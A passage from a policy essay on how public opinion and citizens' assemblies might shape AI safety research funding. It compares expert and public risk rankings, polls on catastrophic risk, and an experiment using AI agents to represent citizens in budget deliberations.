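| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% | 26.8% (weapons and cyberattacks) |
| Fakes and disinformation | 77% | 22.1% (disinformation and influence) |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Outside the top five |
| AI that is too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | 21.6% (dangerous capabilities) |
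| Job losses | 59% | Outside the top five |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | Outside the top five |
| Concentration of power | No question | 23.5% |
| Overreliance | No question | Eighth of 24 |

Experts and the public both put malicious use first. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports much the same for public opinion around the world, with cybersecurity as the top concern, followed closely by manipulation, privacy and jobs. A funder who paid for research on misuse would therefore have the support of both groups.

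AI experts and the public differ more on jobs. According to daily.dev's *Stanford report highlights growing disconnect between AI insiders and everyone else*, which summarises Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the American public expected AI to have a good effect on jobs. For the economy as a whole, the figures were 69% and 21%. AI experts know more about the technology but not necessarily about labour markets, and their own job prospects are unusually good. Public worry also varies from place to place. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 122 Germans who thought AI was unlikely to threaten their careers.

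Bias ranks low on both lists, and the review found that people usually rate it below threats to their security. One likely reason is that most respondents don't expect to suffer from it. If a tenth of the population faces a serious risk of unfair treatment and everyone else faces almost none, a survey that counts every respondent equally will rank the problem low even if it is very bad for the people affected. Research that followed such a ranking would be what Kitcher calls inadequate representation. An assembly could do better, because its members would hear from the people affected before setting any weights.

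Public rankings of AI risks depend heavily on the questions asked. Experts ranked concentration of power second, but the Swiss questionnaire did not include it. In the 2023 American vote, the category that included monopolies and imbalances of power came seventh of 15. These results don't show whether the public cares less about the issue than experts do or has just had fewer chances to say so.

People also seem to recognise more risks when researchers give them specific situations to think about. Earlier research suggested that many people knew of only a few dangers to society. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 960 Americans named a wide variety of risks when they considered how AI might fail in particular settings.

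### What candidates campaigned on

The US midterm elections of November 2026 give a rough idea of which AI issues attract voters who have had no briefing. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. These issues all affect people's daily lives now, and they do not include biological weapons or loss of control.

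A research agenda built on these issues would resemble the vulgar democracy that Kitcher feared. It would leave out misuse, on which the public and experts agree, and it would include electricity prices, which are a real problem but hardly one for AI safety researchers. Still, the campaigns are weak evidence of what voters want. Candidates choose issues on which they can promise something, and lower bills are easier to promise than control of future AI. AI also doesn't seem to have decided many votes. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that it mattered mainly in some local races and ballot measures.

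### Does the public neglect catastrophic risk?

Polls show widespread concern that AI might threaten human survival. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 73% of Americans had this concern, although they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar result two weeks earlier. The sharpest critic of Cremer and Kemp predicted that a representative assembly would dramatically cut funding for AI safety. These polls suggest that any such cut would not be because ordinary people dismiss the danger.

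It is easy to express concern when a pollster asks about one danger at a time, but one question in the Swiss questionnaire limited people to two priorities for their country's AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all the choices, more than twice the 9.1% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Data protection received 36.4%, which EPFL also reports as 68% of respondents. If the same ratio holds for the other options, about 40% of respondents chose uncontrolled AI and about 17% chose unemployment. The American voters surveyed in 2023, well before the incidents of 2026, ranked advanced AI third among the 11 categories that named a risk.

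The Swiss assembly's results give the critic some support, however. After four days, its members settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible use. None of their proposals deals specifically with systems that escape human control, though their opening message asks for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. The members may have become less worried about losing control of AI, or they may have thought Switzerland could do little about it. Their task was to advise Swiss society and politicians, so they had good reason to prefer proposals that a small country could carry out.

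Fear of a catastrophe may also lead people to want something other than research. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone could reasonably think a slower pace would do more good than another $10 million for laboratories. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly on that question.

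The critic's prediction was about the whole world, but most of this evidence comes from two rich countries. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their main worries for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The result doesn't show whether people were thinking of extinction or of their jobs. The polls do count against the idea that ordinary people can't take the danger seriously. Nobody has asked a representative group whether they would pay for research on it if that meant less research on something else.

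### AI agents that stand in for citizens

One way to ask such questions more often would be to let an AI system speak for each person. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. An agent interviews a person about a subject and then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round, a separate system drafts a policy, and the agents respond to the draft.

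The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented people had to write rules for large groups of AI agents. The agents agreed as soon as the procedure allowed, apparently because vague wording satisfied everyone. The researchers then switched to budgets, where agreement is harder, and had each group divide 100% among four priorities within one topic. The privacy priorities were consent to the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

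In nearly 6,000 of these budget discussions, again with invented people, the researchers measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

Suppose someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

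Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their person's preferences in numbers, or spoke later in the round. The underlying model also mattered, and Claude Opus 5 was the most influential of the five tested. Instructing agents to argue analytically, instead of with stories and emotion, made no significant difference. None of the things that helped has much to do with being right. If such a system controlled real money, people who knew how to instruct an agent would have an advantage, and eventually everyone might tell their agent to cooperate less and write longer messages.

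In another experiment, 746 real people each tried three procedures: taking part in a discussion themselves, having an agent represent them, and being interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system. Anthis and colleagues write that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, but that figure comes from one questionnaire. By their other two measures of satisfaction, agents closed about 58% and 40%. On fairness, agents did nearly as well as direct participation.

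There is less evidence on how accurately the agents represented people. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions correctly and hadn't put words in their mouths, although one felt that the agent "was steamrolled". But people can only judge whether an agent repeated what they had already told it. A better test would have the same person deliberate with and without an agent, to see whether the agent accepts the same compromises as the person.

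Every other member of each group was also an AI system playing an invented person, even when the participant spoke for themselves. So the experiment can show how people feel about the procedure, but the budgets don't show what the American public wants. When asked, participants split evenly between preferring discussion with other humans and preferring to use an agent.

The greatest loss from using an agent is that the person it represents isn't there to learn, and learning is the first step of Kitcher's procedure. The agent can read every argument and adjust its position, but the person may know no more than before. Participants revised their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after using an agent and 15.4 after taking part directly, so the measured loss was small. However, the experiment had no group that simply answered twice, and few people would divide 100 points the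 same way on two occasions, so some of the movement was probably noise.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help citizens deliberate without replacing their judgment. It can summarise long debates, translate, and help people express themselves. They point out that ordinary citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members because good facilitation is expensive, and that AI could make larger ones affordable. For AI safety research, this seems a better use of AI than having agents deliberate on people's behalf. One advantage of agents is that they could discuss confidential material about a company's models or a biological threat. But the people they represented couldn't check what the agents had agreed to, and the company that built the agents might have an interest in the result.

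### Publics that last

Some critics think that forums of randomly chosen people, with or without AI, are the wrong place to look for public opinion. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that people mostly form their political views in families, churches, unions and movements, rather than alone before a discussion. The essay follows the philosopher John Dewey, for whom a public forms when people who share a problem recognise it and act together. Unlike members of an assembly, who disperse when it ends, members of such a group keep dealing with one another, so they learn to compromise, and they can make trouble for a decision-maker who ignores them.

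The essay's best example is an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and donors' families, who understood the problem differently. The groups took a decade to reach a rough compromise that most of them could accept. Like a research budget, the algorithm had to weigh the interests of people who all had a good claim.

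This criticism helps explain why so many forums have had little effect. The 2023 participants had no organisation that could ask OpenAI a year later which tests it had built. A union of translators or a group of parents whose children had become dependent on chatbots could have asked.

Lasting movements form most easily around harms that people have already suffered. Nobody has yet suffered a lasting loss of control over AI, and future generations can't campaign. Movements can still form around such risks, as they have around nuclear war and climate change, and Transformer reported that campaign groups for AI safety did well in the midterms. However, some of the money behind such groups may come from the same donors who fund the research, so a funder who listened to them might partly be hearing its own views. Donors would find it harder to organise randomly chosen participants in this way.

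The essay accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement ordinary politics. In AI safety, an assembly could compare risks that have organised victims with risks that don't, which no single campaign has a reason to do fairly. Established groups could help choose its witnesses and keep pressing the funder after the assembly ends.
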